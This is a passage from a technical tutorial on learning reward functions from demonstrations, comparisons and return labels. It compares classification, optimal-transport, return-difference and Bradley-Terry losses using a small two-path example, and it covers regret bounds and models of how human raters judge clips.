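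In the two-path problem, suppose the expert always goes through B and the unlabelled runs split evenly between B and C. Every run visits A, so r is 1 there, while it is 2 at B and 0 at C. The scores at A, B and C are therefore 1/2, 2/3 and 0. An agent that earns each score as it leaves the state gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83 through B and 0.5 through C, so it goes through B and has no regret.

The loss can also rank the earlier candidate rewards if the classifier scores moves instead of states and the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−R)) turns each reward R into a number between 0 and 1.

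| Reward | Classification loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Best classifier | 0.95 | 0 |
| Zero for every move | 1.39 | up to 0.5 |
| True reward | 1.62 | 0 |
| Reversed candidate | 1.65 | 0.5 |
| Shaped candidate | 2.19 | 0 |

A reward of zero everywhere has a lower loss than the true reward, and the reversed candidate has almost the same loss as the true reward. The loss works well for finding the classifier in the top row, but it is a poor measure of rewards obtained in other ways.

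The ratio can also be higher at the worse state. The Boltzmann demonstrator from the first section goes through B 62% of the time. If the unlabelled runs go through B 80% of the time, r is 0.78 at B and 1.9 at C, and the scores are 0.44 and 0.65. The agent goes through C and loses 0.5, because the classifier rewards states that are more common in the demonstrations than in the unlabelled runs, even if the demonstrator visits them less than half the time. ORIL therefore assumes that successes are proportionally rarer in the unlabelled set than in the demonstrations.

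### Successes filed as failures

In ORIL's experiments with a simulated robot arm, about a quarter of the 8,000 episodes for each task were successful, and one in sixteen of those became a demonstration. That left roughly 1,800 successful episodes in the unlabelled set as false negatives, whose scores the loss pushes towards 0. When states are camera images, no two are identical, so a flexible classifier can memorise the demonstrations and score them 1 and everything else 0.

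*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem when the unlabelled runs come from the agent during training. Early on, the agent always fails, so any successful run must be a demonstration. Once the agent also succeeds, the classifier can tell those successes from demonstrations only by quirks of the demonstrations that are unrelated to the task. The agent's successes may then receive as little reward as its failures.

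Positive-unlabelled learning, a way to train a classifier without any negative examples, corrects for this. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, apply it to rewards, and ORIL adopts it for fixed data. Suppose a fraction η of the unlabelled states comes from expert-like behaviour and the rest from failures, with frequencies p_F:

p_U = η p_E + (1 − η) p_F.

The learner has no labelled failures, but it can rearrange this equation to get their contribution to the loss:

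A discriminator can learn to tell expert behaviour from failures without labelled failures. Suppose a fraction η of the unlabelled data is expert behaviour, distributed like the labelled expert data, and the rest is failures. If D is the discriminator's estimated probability that behaviour is expert, then (1 − η) · failure average of −log(1 − D) = unlabelled average of −log(1 − D) − η · expert average of −log(1 − D), and both averages on the right can be estimated from the available data.

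The corrected loss is therefore

η · expert average of −log D + unlabelled average of −log(1 − D) − η · expert average of −log(1 − D).

The same derivative calculation as before gives D*(s) = η r, the probability that an unlabelled visit to s came from the expert-like part. In the two-path problem, if η, the expert fraction of the unlabelled data, is set to 0.5, then D* is 0.5 × 2 = 1 at B and 0 at C.

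The method needs a value for η, and too high a value can leave the loss with no lower bound. With η = 0.75, the weight on −log(1 − D(B)) is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so the loss falls without limit as D(B) approaches 1. The same can happen with the correct η if a neural network memorises the demonstrations, because the subtracted term then grows without limit. Xu and Denil use a version of the loss that stops the estimated failure term from falling below zero, or below a small negative allowance.

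ORIL set η to 0.5 on every task, although only about a quarter of the arm's episodes succeeded. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) also reports that results were not sensitive to η. Its method first uses a corrected classifier to find unlabelled states that are safe to treat as failures, then trains the final classifier to tell the demonstrations from those states.

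Both r/(1 + r) and η r increase with r, so with unlimited data the correction never changes which of two states scores higher. It does change the spacing between scores, which matters when an agent sums them along a path, and it changes what a network learns from limited data. It doesn't fix the learner's problem with the Boltzmann demonstrator above, where η = 0.5 gives 0.39 at B and 0.95 at C.

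On two of the arm tasks, the average returns, out of a possible 400, were:

| Training method | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
| Copy all the data | 103 | 210 |
| Reward of 1 for demonstrations, 0 for the rest | 58 | 208 |
| Plain classifier | 173 | 232 |
| Corrected classifier | 214 | 257 |
| True rewards | 312 | 300 |

ORIL already gives the plain classifier some protection against memorising by randomly distorting its input images and training it on only half of the unlabelled data. Adding the correction improved results on both tasks, but on the slide task they remained far below those obtained with the true rewards. ORIL's other remedy penalises the classifier if it can tell expert episodes from unlabelled ones by their first ten observations, before any relevant behaviour has happened. This penalty did about as well as the correction on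 the slide task (224) and much worse on the stacking task (178).

Xu and Denil use the same tool to reduce the reward overestimation described in the previous section. They treat states with reward labels as positive examples and the agent's states as unlabelled, train a corrected classifier, and set the predicted reward to zero wherever the classifier's score is 0.5 or less. Like a pessimistic margin, this keeps the agent from pursuing high predicted rewards in states far from the labelled ones.

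### Rewarding closeness to the expert

If the unlabelled runs never visit the expert's states, the learned reward r is zero at every unlabelled state. A near miss and a complete failure then get the same reward, so the policy has no signal to improve from. A reward based on the distance between states avoids this because it is still higher for runs that come closer to the expert's states.

Optimal transport extends a distance between states to a distance between sets of states. It treats each set as a pile of sand and finds the way to reshape one pile into the other with the least work, where the work of a move is the amount of sand times the distance it travels. If B and C are 1 apart, turning the even split into the expert's pile means moving half the sand from C to B, which takes 0.5 units of work.

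Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, explain that the same cost has a dual form:

The Wasserstein distance W measures how far expert behaviour is from unlabelled behaviour. It is the largest value, over all allowed functions f, of the average of f on expert data minus its average on unlabelled data. A function f is allowed if, for every pair of points x and y, f(x) − f(y) is at most the distance from x to y.

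The critic f acts as the classifier, but the limit on its slope keeps its value from jumping between neighbouring states. Here the best critic is 1 at B and 0 at C, and the difference is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which again equals the transport cost. An agent can use the critic as its reward.

Most critic methods, including adversarial imitation, retrain the critic against the agent's own behaviour as the agent learns. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis, 2025) uses a critic made of two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to match the first's outputs on the demonstrations and to get them wrong on the agent's data. The reward is higher where the second network's error is lower. The method worked on control tasks, including a simulated humanoid, with as few as 20 demonstrated transitions, but the agent has to interact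 with the environment.

With a fixed log, a learner can skip the critic and read rewards off the transport plan. Optimal transport reward labelling, a 2023 method that the survey describes, spreads one unit of sand evenly over the states of an unlabelled run and another over the states of a demonstration, and finds the cheapest plan Γ. The reward at step t is

r(s_t) = −Σ c(s_t, e_j) · Γ(t, j), summed over the demonstration states e_j,

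where c is the distance and Γ(t, j) is the amount of sand that moves from s_t to e_j. A run through C gets 0 at A and −0.5 at C, while a run through B gets 0 at both.

All these rewards depend on the choice of distance. Two positions on either side of a wall are close in coordinates but far apart for an agent that has to walk around it. The plan also ignores the order of states, so a run that visits the expert's states backwards gets a perfect score.

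### Does the transport plan earn its keep?

Using minus the distance from s_t to the nearest demonstration state as the reward takes much less compute. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2026) compares this reward with optimal transport and with two methods that take timing into account. One allows transport only between steps at similar times. The other cuts the demonstration into as many segments as the run has steps and compares each step only with its own segment, without solving a transport problem.

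The offline tests used one demonstration per dataset and trained policies with two offline reinforcement learning algorithms, IQL and ReBRAC. In the online tests, an agent learned simulated manipulation tasks from scratch with two demonstrations. The table gives average normalised scores for the offline tests, where about 100 is expert level, and average success rates in percent for the online tests.

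| Reward | Walking and running, IQL | Walking and running, ReBRAC | Mazes, IQL | Manipulation, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 74 | 84 | 64 | 44 |
| Transport with timing | 77 | 84 | 64 | 50 |
| Matching segments | 79 | 84 | 64 | 49 |
| Nearest expert state | 75 | 84 | 67 | 0 |
| True reward | 79 | 88 | 65 | 21 |

With a fixed log, the transport plan gave no benefit over the nearest-state distance. In the online tests, the nearest-state distance failed on all nine tasks. The two-path problem shows why. A is an expert state, so an agent that could wait there would earn the best possible reward, 0, forever. A fixed log seems to hide this flaw when it contains many runs that make progress and the policy learner stays close to them. The true reward did poorly online because the agent earned it only on success and rarely succeeded by chance.

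Timing also mattered offline once there were more demonstrations. The two methods without timing got worse as the number rose from 1 to 20, because a state was then more likely to be close to a demonstration state from the wrong stage of the task.

*Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (Qu, Li and Zhang, 2026) changes the distance measure instead. It trains a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from corrupted data, on 32-step segments of the log. The model represents each segment internally as a list of numbers. The reward for a segment is the average of −log(1 + distance/σ) over the nearest expert segments, where distance is measured between these lists and σ sets the scale. The logarithm keeps the reward informative far from the expert.

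The hardest mixed logs contained about a million transitions of random or mediocre locomotion and only 30 expert trajectories, and the learner had one demonstration without its actions. These are the scores for the mediocre logs, alongside those of the best of three methods that match the expert's visit frequencies.

| Task | Best matching method | Embedding reward, IQL | Embedding reward, ReBRAC |
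|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 57 | 62 | 97 |
| Half-cheetah | 66 | 43 | 92 |
| Walker | 81 | 77 | 108 |
| Ant | 101 | 96 | 130 |

The same reward gave very different results with the two algorithms, and Qu and colleagues had modified ReBRAC to copy expert-like steps more strongly, so the gains can't all come from the reward. On random logs with 30 expert trajectories, the embedding reward with ReBRAC was clearly best only on the half-cheetah. On a door-opening task with a simulated hand, where a cloned policy produced most of the log, it scored 11, while the best of the matching methods scored 101. Qu and colleagues suggest that cloned data are consistent enough for visit ratios to work well.

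### Demonstrators of unknown skill

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) drops the earlier assumption that the learner knows which trajectories are demonstrations. The data come from several demonstrators of unknown skill. A fraction α_i of demonstrator i's state-action pairs are good, and the rest are bad. The method, LEOS-IL, trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each pair. If the demonstrators' skills differ, the classifier's output and the α_i together determine how likely each pair is to be good. LEOS-IL alternates between estimating these probabilities and estimating the α_i.

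Suppose one demonstrator goes through B in 90% of her runs and another in 10%. The method can sort the runs into two types, but it cannot tell which type is good. An expert therefore checks a few pairs, and the method swaps the labels if most are wrong. Pan and colleagues used five checks and found that one check worked about as well. The ambiguity is again between a reward and its negation, so one bit of outside information is enough to resolve it.

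In the harder of two tests, the six demonstrators were good only 5% to 15% of the time. LEOS-IL first learned from the data, then refined its scores while the agent practised in the environment. Before practice, between 43% and 79% of the pairs it marked as good really were good, depending on the task. Afterwards the range was 88% to 99.9%. The final returns were:

| Task | Best rival using all the data | LEOS-IL | Adversarial imitation given only the good pairs |
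|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,473 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,976 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 49 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker | 1,140 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

The data suit the method because Pan and colleagues made them by mixing pairs from one good controller and one bad one, as the model assumes. Real demonstrators fail in different ways, which the tests don't cover.

### What resemblance guarantees

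A low classification loss shows that the demonstrations are easy to tell from the unlabelled runs, but it does not bound the distance between the score and the true reward, even if that distance ignores shaping and scale. Suppose the example had a third path, through D, that the expert also never takes. C and D would both score 0, whether the true reward for leaving D was 1.9 or −100. If the path through B then closed, the agent could not use the scores to choose between C and D. Xu and Denil say that the proxy reward is for imitation and does not aim to recover the environment's reward.

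Even imitation needs an extra condition. Pan and colleagues point out that an agent with exact scores may concentrate its visits on the few highest-scoring places instead of spreading them as the expert does. For example, if the two-path problem let an agent wait at B, the corrected score would give it 1 per step for staying there, though the expert never waits. They prove that the agent recovers the expert's behaviour if no available policy can gain by concentrating its visits in this way and the data cover everything the agent might do.

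Suppose, though, that the agent's visits do end up close to the expert's. Scale both occupancy measures to sum to one, and let W be the transport cost between them. If the true reward changes by at most K per unit of distance, then R/K is an allowed critic in the dual formula, so its average under the two occupancies differs by at most W. Since a policy's value is its average reward divided by 1 − γ,

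|J(expert) − J(agent)| ≤ K · W/(1 − γ).

In the two-path problem, an agent that always goes through C differs from the expert only in the second state, which accounts for a quarter of the scaled visits. If B and C are a distance of 1 apart and the other states are far enough away that K is 1, then W is 0.25 and the bound is 0.5, which is exactly what the agent loses. The learner doesn't need to know R, only that R doesn't change too abruptly.

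The main defence of resemblance losses is that they can be enough for people who need only a good policy. Xu and Denil argue that the goal in most imitation problems is to complete the task, so a reward that leads an agent to do so is sufficient. The offline results partly support them. Segment matching equalled the true reward on locomotion with IQL, but the true reward did better with ReBRAC, a stronger learner. On eight hand and maze datasets, Dong and colleagues measured an average of 82 with true rewards and about 60 with rewards from a demonstration.

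The bound also compares the agent with the demonstrator, not with the best policy, so an agent can satisfy it while repeating all of the demonstrator's mistakes. Some of Qu and colleagues' agents outscored their one demonstration, probably because the log contained better runs. A method designed to surpass the demonstrator needs evidence about which behaviour is better, such as a ranking of imperfect trajectories.

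## Losses on differences in return

Anyone who can watch two trajectories can say which is better, and such judgements let a learner rank behaviour that no expert demonstrated. The simplest loss of this kind assumes that the learner also knows how much better one trajectory is. Let G(ξ) be the return of a trajectory under the true reward and Ĝ(ξ) its return under the candidate. The squared return-difference loss is

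L_Δ(R̂) = average of [(Ĝ(ξ₁) − Ĝ(ξ₂)) − (G(ξ₁) − G(ξ₂))]²,

where the average runs over pairs ξ₁, ξ₂ that start in the same state.

The two-path problem has only one pair of different trajectories. The true difference in return between them is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The shaped candidate gives the same difference, so its loss is 0. The reversed candidate gives a difference of 0.725 − 0.775 = −0.05, so its loss is (−0.05 − 0.5)² = 0.3025. The per-step losses and the classification loss ranked these two candidates in the opposite order.

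### Why shaping cancels, and what zero loss identifies

As the first section showed, potential shaping lowers the return of every complete trajectory by Φ(s₀), the potential of its starting state. The difference in return between two trajectories therefore stays the same if they share a starting state, and otherwise changes by the difference between their starting potentials.

Zero loss over every such pair identifies the true reward up to potential shaping. To see this, call G(ξ) − Ĝ(ξ) the offset of a trajectory. Zero loss means that all trajectories from one starting state have the same offset. The same must hold at any later state s. Take one route to s and continue it in two ways. The two full trajectories share the route and have equal offsets, so the two continuations have equal offsets too. Call that common offset Φ(s). A trajectory that moves from s to s′ has a return of R plus γ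 times the return from s′, so

Φ(s) = R − R̂ + γΦ(s′), which rearranges to R̂ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is the shaping formula, and it holds for every transition the agent can reach. The scale of the reward is also fixed. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for comparisons between trajectories with any two starting states, where the potential must be equal at all of them. When each pair shares a starting state, the potential can differ between starting states, but this doesn't change the ranking of policies because no policy chooses where it starts.

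The cancellation depends on comparing complete trajectories. Shaping shifts the return of an n-step clip that ends in state sₙ by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), and the first term can differ between clips that end in different states. If the learner compares only the first moves of the two-path problem, the loss is 0 for the reversed candidate and 4 for the shaped one, so the learner chooses the wrong candidate, as it did with labels on the first moves.

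### From loss to regret

Draw one trajectory from the best policy π* and one from π̂, the best policy under R̂, with the same starting state. The average true gap between them is J(π*) − J(π̂), which is the regret. The average gap under the candidate is at most zero, because π̂ is the best policy there. The regret is therefore no larger than the average error in the gap, and since the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares,

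regret ≤ √L_Δ, with the loss measured on pairs drawn from π* and π̂.

For the reversed candidate, the bound is √0.3025 = 0.55, and the actual regret is 0.5. The bound has no factor of 1/(1 − γ), because the loss already covers whole trajectories.

A log rarely contains the right pairs in the right proportions. If these pairs are K times rarer in the log than the bound assumes, the bound becomes √(K · L_Δ). With 990 runs through B and 10 through C, only 2% of random pairs include both paths, so K is about 50. In long problems K can be extremely large, because covering whole trajectories is much harder than covering single steps.

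Some logs record one score per run, such as the final result of a game. A learner can then fit the returns directly by minimising the average of (Ĝ(ξ) − G(ξ))². *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) calls this least-squares return decomposition, because it splits one score into rewards for individual steps. For random pairs from a single starting state, L_Δ equals twice the variance of the error Ĝ − G. The pairwise loss therefore ignores a constant error in all returns, which direct regression penalises.

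### Replacing the gap with a comparison

When nobody has scored the trajectories, the learner can fall back on the Boltzmann model of comparisons from the first section. Bradley and Terry published its basic form in 1952, and reward models usually build on it, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. With β = 1 and the candidate's returns, the probability depends only on the gap D̂ = Ĝ(ξ₁) − Ĝ(ξ₂):

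P(ξ₁ beats ξ₂) = 1/(1 + exp(−D̂)).

The loss for a comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the candidate reward gave to the observed answer:

L_BT(R̂) = average of log(1 + exp(−(Ĝ(winner) − Ĝ(loser)))).

Suppose people prefer ξ₁ with probability q. The derivative of the average loss with respect to D̂ is P − q, so the loss is lowest when the model's probability equals q. That happens at D̂ = log(q/(1 − q)), which is the true gap if people follow the model with β = 1. Close to this point, the loss exceeds its minimum by about

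½ · q(1 − q) · (D̂ − D)².

The Bradley-Terry loss is approximately the squared return-difference loss with a weight on each pair of trajectories. The weight is greatest when the two returns are nearly equal.

| Reward | Return gap | Squared loss | Bradley-Terry loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | 0 | 0.663 | 0 |
| Shaped candidate | 0.5 | 0 | 0.663 | 0 |
| Zero for every move | 0 | 0.25 | 0.693 | up to 0.5 |
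| Reversed candidate | −0.05 | 0.3025 | 0.700 | 0.5 |

Both losses rank the candidates correctly, but noise makes the ranking hard to detect with the second. Under that loss, the true and reversed rewards differ by only 0.037 per comparison, so a learner needs about 210 comparisons before the difference reaches two standard errors.

The size of the gap in return comes entirely from how often people disagree with themselves or each other. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that the frequency of disagreement is a poor guide to how much an improvement matters, because two improvements that win equally often get the same gap even if one is trivial and the other is vital. Datasets also tend to contain only one comparison for each pair, so the learner can't observe the frequencies and has to pool answers across pairs through the model. In the paper's experiments, the Bradley-Terry assumption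 did not hold, and it predicted people's direct ratings badly. Those experiments used responses from language models, but the argument applies equally to trajectories.

Other losses use only the order of the returns. *Soft-TAC*, from *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), passes the return gap through a tanh function, which levels off at −1 and 1, and multiplies the result by the label. As the function becomes steeper, the rewards that minimise the loss become exactly those that reproduce every label. In the two-path problem, these are the rewards with a positive gap, all of which give zero regret. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) starts from ratings, such as bad, fair and good. It draws one trajectory from each rating class, which gives a ranking with no ties, and applies a squared error to the ranking. When outcomes are random, order alone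 does not always determine a good policy, as the coin-toss example in the first section showed.

### Where the comparisons come from

The direct method is to ask people to compare or rate clips of trajectories. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses clips of at most 50 steps, as is common. It fits comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss and numerical ratings with a squared error. It also turns demonstrations into comparisons by assuming that a demonstration is better than a trajectory from a policy that acts at random.

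Rankings need fewer questions than separate pairwise comparisons, because putting 12 trajectories in order supplies 66 comparisons. T-REX, the method in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), learns from ranked demonstrations, none of which has to be good. On Atari games, agents trained on its rewards did significantly better than the demonstrator. This is possible because a ranking shows a direction of improvement. If wider roads rank higher, a fitted reward may keep rising with width and favour a road wider than any in the data. This extrapolation assumes that the true reward also keeps rising, which can't be tested with the ranking.

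T-REX tolerated a modest number of ranking mistakes. It also worked without human rankings, when the ranking came from the order of an agent's attempts during learning, on the assumption that later attempts were better.

D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Niekum introduced later in 2019, gets a ranking from unranked demonstrations. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, then runs the copy with increasing amounts of random action and ranks runs with less noise higher. In the two-path problem, a copy that always goes through B has an average return of 1. If it picks at random with probability ε, its average return falls to 1 − 0.25ε, so the ranking is right on average. Individual runs can still be ranked wrongly or have equal returns, since a noisy run often goes through B as well.

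D-REX fails if the demonstrator is worse than chance. If the demonstrator always goes through C, a policy cloned from them does better as noise is added, so D-REX would rank the runs backwards and the learned reward would favour C. Like the methods in the previous section, D-REX needs outside information that the demonstrator is on the whole trying to do well.

### Fitting only the spread of returns

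An expert without time to judge individual trajectories may still be able to estimate how quality is distributed across the whole collection, for example that a tenth of the trajectories are excellent and half are poor. Haug, Ovinnikov and Bykovets (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Matching of Optimality Profiles*, call such a distribution an optimality profile. Their loss is the Wasserstein distance between the profile and the distribution of returns that the candidate reward assigns to the trajectories. Returns are single numbers, so the optimal transport plan matches them to the profile's values in order of size.

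The profile can describe the reward at each step or the discounted return from each step onwards. The return is usually more informative. In a large grid with a goal worth +10 and a trap worth −10, an agent that heads for the goal and one that heads for the trap both earn about 0 at nearly every step. Their per-step rewards therefore have almost the same distribution, but their returns differ widely.

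Suppose half the runs in the two-path log go through B and half through C, so the profile is half 1 and half 0.5. The shaped candidate matches the profile exactly, and the reversed candidate is at a distance of 0.225. But a third candidate, which gives 1 for leaving B and 2 for leaving C, also matches exactly and has the largest possible regret. It swaps the returns of the two paths, and the profile does not include which run earned which return.

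Haug and colleagues show that this problem is general. Any rearrangement of the states that preserves how often the logged runs visit each region also preserves the loss, and large problems have a great many such rearrangements. An uneven log rules some of them out. For example, with 990 runs through B and 10 through C, the swapped candidate is at a distance of 0.49.

They therefore add a few ordered pairs, scored with the Bradley-Terry loss, or a few trajectories with known returns. One correct comparison is enough to reject the swapped candidate. With this supervision, policies trained on the learned rewards outperformed the demonstrations, and the method tolerated some noise in the profile.

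### How much data the guarantees require

The regret bound above takes the loss as given. Two recent analyses work out how much data a learner needs.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, study comparisons between two actions in the same state, with a neural network as the reward model. They assume that the true reward is bounded and smooth and that the comparison model is known. With N comparisons and a network of suitable size, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of the order of

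[d^β · N^(−β/(d + 2β)) + √(log(1/δ)/N)]^(1/(3 − 2α)).

Here d is the number of input dimensions and β measures the smoothness of the reward (not the β of Boltzmann choice). α, between 0 and 1, measures how clear people's preferences are. Formally, the fraction of states in which the best action beats a rival with probability within t of one half must shrink at least as fast as t^(α/(1 − α)). Clear preferences help because an agent picks the wrong action only when the error in the learned rewards exceeds the true gap between the actions.

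With 10 input dimensions and β = 2, the first term in the bracket shrinks as N^(−1/7). If preferences are as clear as possible, the bound shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes 128 times as many comparisons. If nothing is known about their clarity, α is 0 and the bound shrinks as N^(−1/21), so halving it takes about two million times as many. These are upper bounds for the worst reward of a given smoothness, and a simple reward may be much easier to learn.

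The result covers one-shot choices, such as picking a response to a prompt. Comparisons within a state can't determine a constant added to all of that state's rewards, so Luo and colleagues make the rewards in each state sum to zero. This is harmless when there is only one decision, but in the two-path problem B has a single exit, so no comparison within B could show that leaving it is worth 2.

Sequential problems are the subject of Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*. They consider a fixed log of n trajectories with H steps each, no discount and rewards between 0 and 1. Each trajectory has a single noisy label whose average is its return. Their algorithm, OPAC, fits per-step rewards to these labels by squared error, estimates the value of its current policy pessimistically, improves the policy and repeats. Leaving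 out logarithms, they prove that

regret ≲ H² · √(C/n),

where C is the coverage ratio of the best policy, counted step by step. The guarantee needs a class of candidate rewards that contains the true one, and a class of value functions rich enough to express the values that the algorithm computes along the way.

Ren and Xie also prove a matching lower bound. For long horizons, any method can have a regret of the order of H²/√n, even in a problem with deterministic transitions, two actions and a C of at most 2. A regret of ε can therefore require about H⁴/ε² trajectories with one label each. With a label on every step, the known lower bound is about H³/ε² trajectories. If a method attains that bound, learning from one label per trajectory takes up to H times as many trajectories but about the same number of labels, since the other method uses H labels on each trajectory.

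Step-by-step coverage is enough, despite the size of K in the earlier regret bound, because returns are sums. A log of random behaviour may never contain the best trajectory, but it contains many runs with each action at each step, and comparing the average returns of those runs shows how much each action contributes to the return.

This argument fails when the label is not a sum. Ren and Xie consider a task that succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the label is a product of zeros and ones. They prove that any learner may need about 2^H trajectories, where H is the number of steps. With 30 steps, getting the regret below 1/8 can take about 270 million. Nearly every label in such a log is 0, and a run that got 29 steps right gets the same label as one that got none right. For other ways of combining rewards, they define a coefficient that compares the differences between two per-step rewards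 with the differences that remain in the labels. If this coefficient and a similar one for value estimates are both moderate, polynomially many trajectories are enough for objectives with a suitable step-by-step structure.

When the labels are comparisons, OPAC replaces the squared error with the Bradley-Terry loss. The leading term of the bound is still H²√(C/n), multiplied by constants that depend on the comparison model. Ren and Xie treat the model as fixed, but these constants may not be small. A pair has weight q(1 − q), where q is the probability that the first trajectory is preferred. This weight is 0.25 when the returns are equal and about 0.00005 when they differ by 10. If most pairs in a log differ by that much, the results of the comparisons are nearly certain in advance and give little information about the size of the difference.

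### What people judge when they compare clips

Both analyses assume that people choose according to the reward in what they are shown. This is plausible for complete runs from the same start, but raters usually see short clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the reward in a clip its partial return and argue that people do not judge by it. One of their examples compares a car that speeds towards a wall but has not yet hit it with a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the second contains a penalty, but most people would prefer the second.

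One proposal is that people judge a clip by regret, which is how far each action falls short of the best one available. The regret of an action is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where V*(s) is the best expected return from state s and Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and then acting optimally. The negative of regret is called the advantage. The model applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the negated total regret of each clip.

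To test the regret and partial-return models, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people on a delivery task in a 10 × 10 grid, after teaching them the rewards as amounts of money. The regret model predicted the choices better and led to better policies, even though some of the comparisons were collected solely to help the partial-return model. This is good evidence for the regret model on short clips in a simple task that people understand, but weaker evidence for tasks in which raters cannot tell a good action from a bad one.

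*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) focuses on that weakness. How a person judges an action depends on what she believes will happen next, and she may be wrong. The paper suggests using the bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus V(s_T), her own estimate of the future return from the clip's last state. When a clip has deterministic transitions, its negated regret equals its bootstrapped return, computed with the correct V*, minus V* at its first state. The regret and bootstrapped-return models therefore agree on such clips if they start in the same state and the rater's beliefs are right.

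In the two-path problem, the models give these scores to the first moves:

| What the rater scores | Move to B | Move to C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negated regret | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bootstrapped return, correct beliefs | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bootstrapped return, rater thinks B has no exit | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

With unlimited comparisons, these models identify different things.

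When clips have equal length, comparing their partial returns cannot reveal a constant added to every reward, because the constant raises both returns equally. This doesn't matter if all runs last equally long, but it can reverse what the agent learns to do in a task that ends on success. For example, if the true reward is −1 for each step towards a goal, and the learner recovers +1 per step, its agent will avoid the goal forever. One-step clips also contain no information about the discount. By contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons between clips of every length, including empty ones, would determine the reward of every possible transition.

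Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based comparisons identify the set of optimal policies, with or without noise and even when the discount is unknown. Clips that contain only optimal actions have zero regret and rank above all others, so the top-ranked clips show which actions are optimal. Noisy comparisons also determine every advantage, because they give differences in advantage and the best action in each state has an advantage of 0. Skalse and colleagues show that the advantages determine the reward up to shaping and S′-redistribution, which is enough to rank all policies. All of this requires the rater to know how the environment works. If she wrongly thinks that B has no exit, a learner that relies on her judgement of the first moves will send its agent through C and lose 0.5.

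A bootstrapped-return learner fits the reward and V together, so it can attribute the rater's mistake to V. The mistake doesn't affect clips that run to the end, and in those the path through B still beats the path through C by 0.5. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works in general under two assumptions: some reward function expresses the rater's preferences over complete futures, and she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines after it. Then, in any pair of reward and V that reproduces all her choices, the reward ranks futures as she does. In their simulations, the learner recovered the reward from choices based on false beliefs. Partial return is the special case in which V is constant. Unlike partial return, bootstrapped return requires learning a second unknown function. The human data so far compare regret only with partial return,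 not with bootstrapped return.

Most practical systems still fit partial return, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why this often works. If people judge by regret, the learner learns the advantages and uses them as rewards. In the two-path problem these are −0.5 for the move to C and 0 for the other moves, which is the true reward after shaping with V* as the potential, so the return gap is still 0.5 and the loss L_Δ is 0. However, estimation errors can make a loop of actions appear to have a positive total advantage, and an agent can then repeat it for ever. Taking the action with the highest learned advantage in each state, without further planning, avoids this.

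The outcome is worse if the reward model can depend only on the state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers people who compare single moves from the same state by bootstrapped return, and a learner that fits partial return. The learner can then explain a preference for moving to a state only by making the state itself rewarding, and under mild conditions on the data the learned reward equals V plus a constant. Suppose an agent could wait at B for zero reward. B has value 2 because of the exit, so the learned reward would be 2 for every step of waiting there, and an agent that maximised it would never leave.

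## The duality gap of the demonstrator

A demonstration contains comparisons that nobody had to make explicitly. If a driver is good at driving, the route she took is at least as good as every other route open to her, including routes that appear nowhere in the log. A learner can check a candidate reward against all of these comparisons at once. It finds the best policy under the candidate and measures how far the demonstrator falls short of it:

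L_gap(R̂) = Ĵ(best policy under R̂) − Ĵ(π_E),

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy and Ĵ is value under the candidate reward. The loss is zero when the demonstrator is optimal under R̂, and it is never negative. The formula does not contain the true reward. It does require the learner to know enough about the environment to work out what other policies would have earned.

Suppose the demonstrator in the two-path problem always goes through B.

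| Reward | Best value | Demonstrator's value | Gap | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped candidate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero for every move | 0 | 0 | 0 | up to 0.5 |
| Reversed candidate | 0.775 | 0.725 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Scaling the reward changes the gap, but shaping does not, because it shifts both values by the same amount. Dividing the reversed candidate by 100 cuts its gap to 0.0005 but leaves its regret at 0.5, so a small gap is weak evidence of low regret unless the reward's scale is fixed.

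### Two linear programs for one control problem

To compute the gap directly, a learner has to find the best policy under R̂, and has to find it again whenever R̂ changes. Linear programming, which optimises a linear function subject to linear constraints, avoids this repetition. One linear program looks for a number V(s) for every state:

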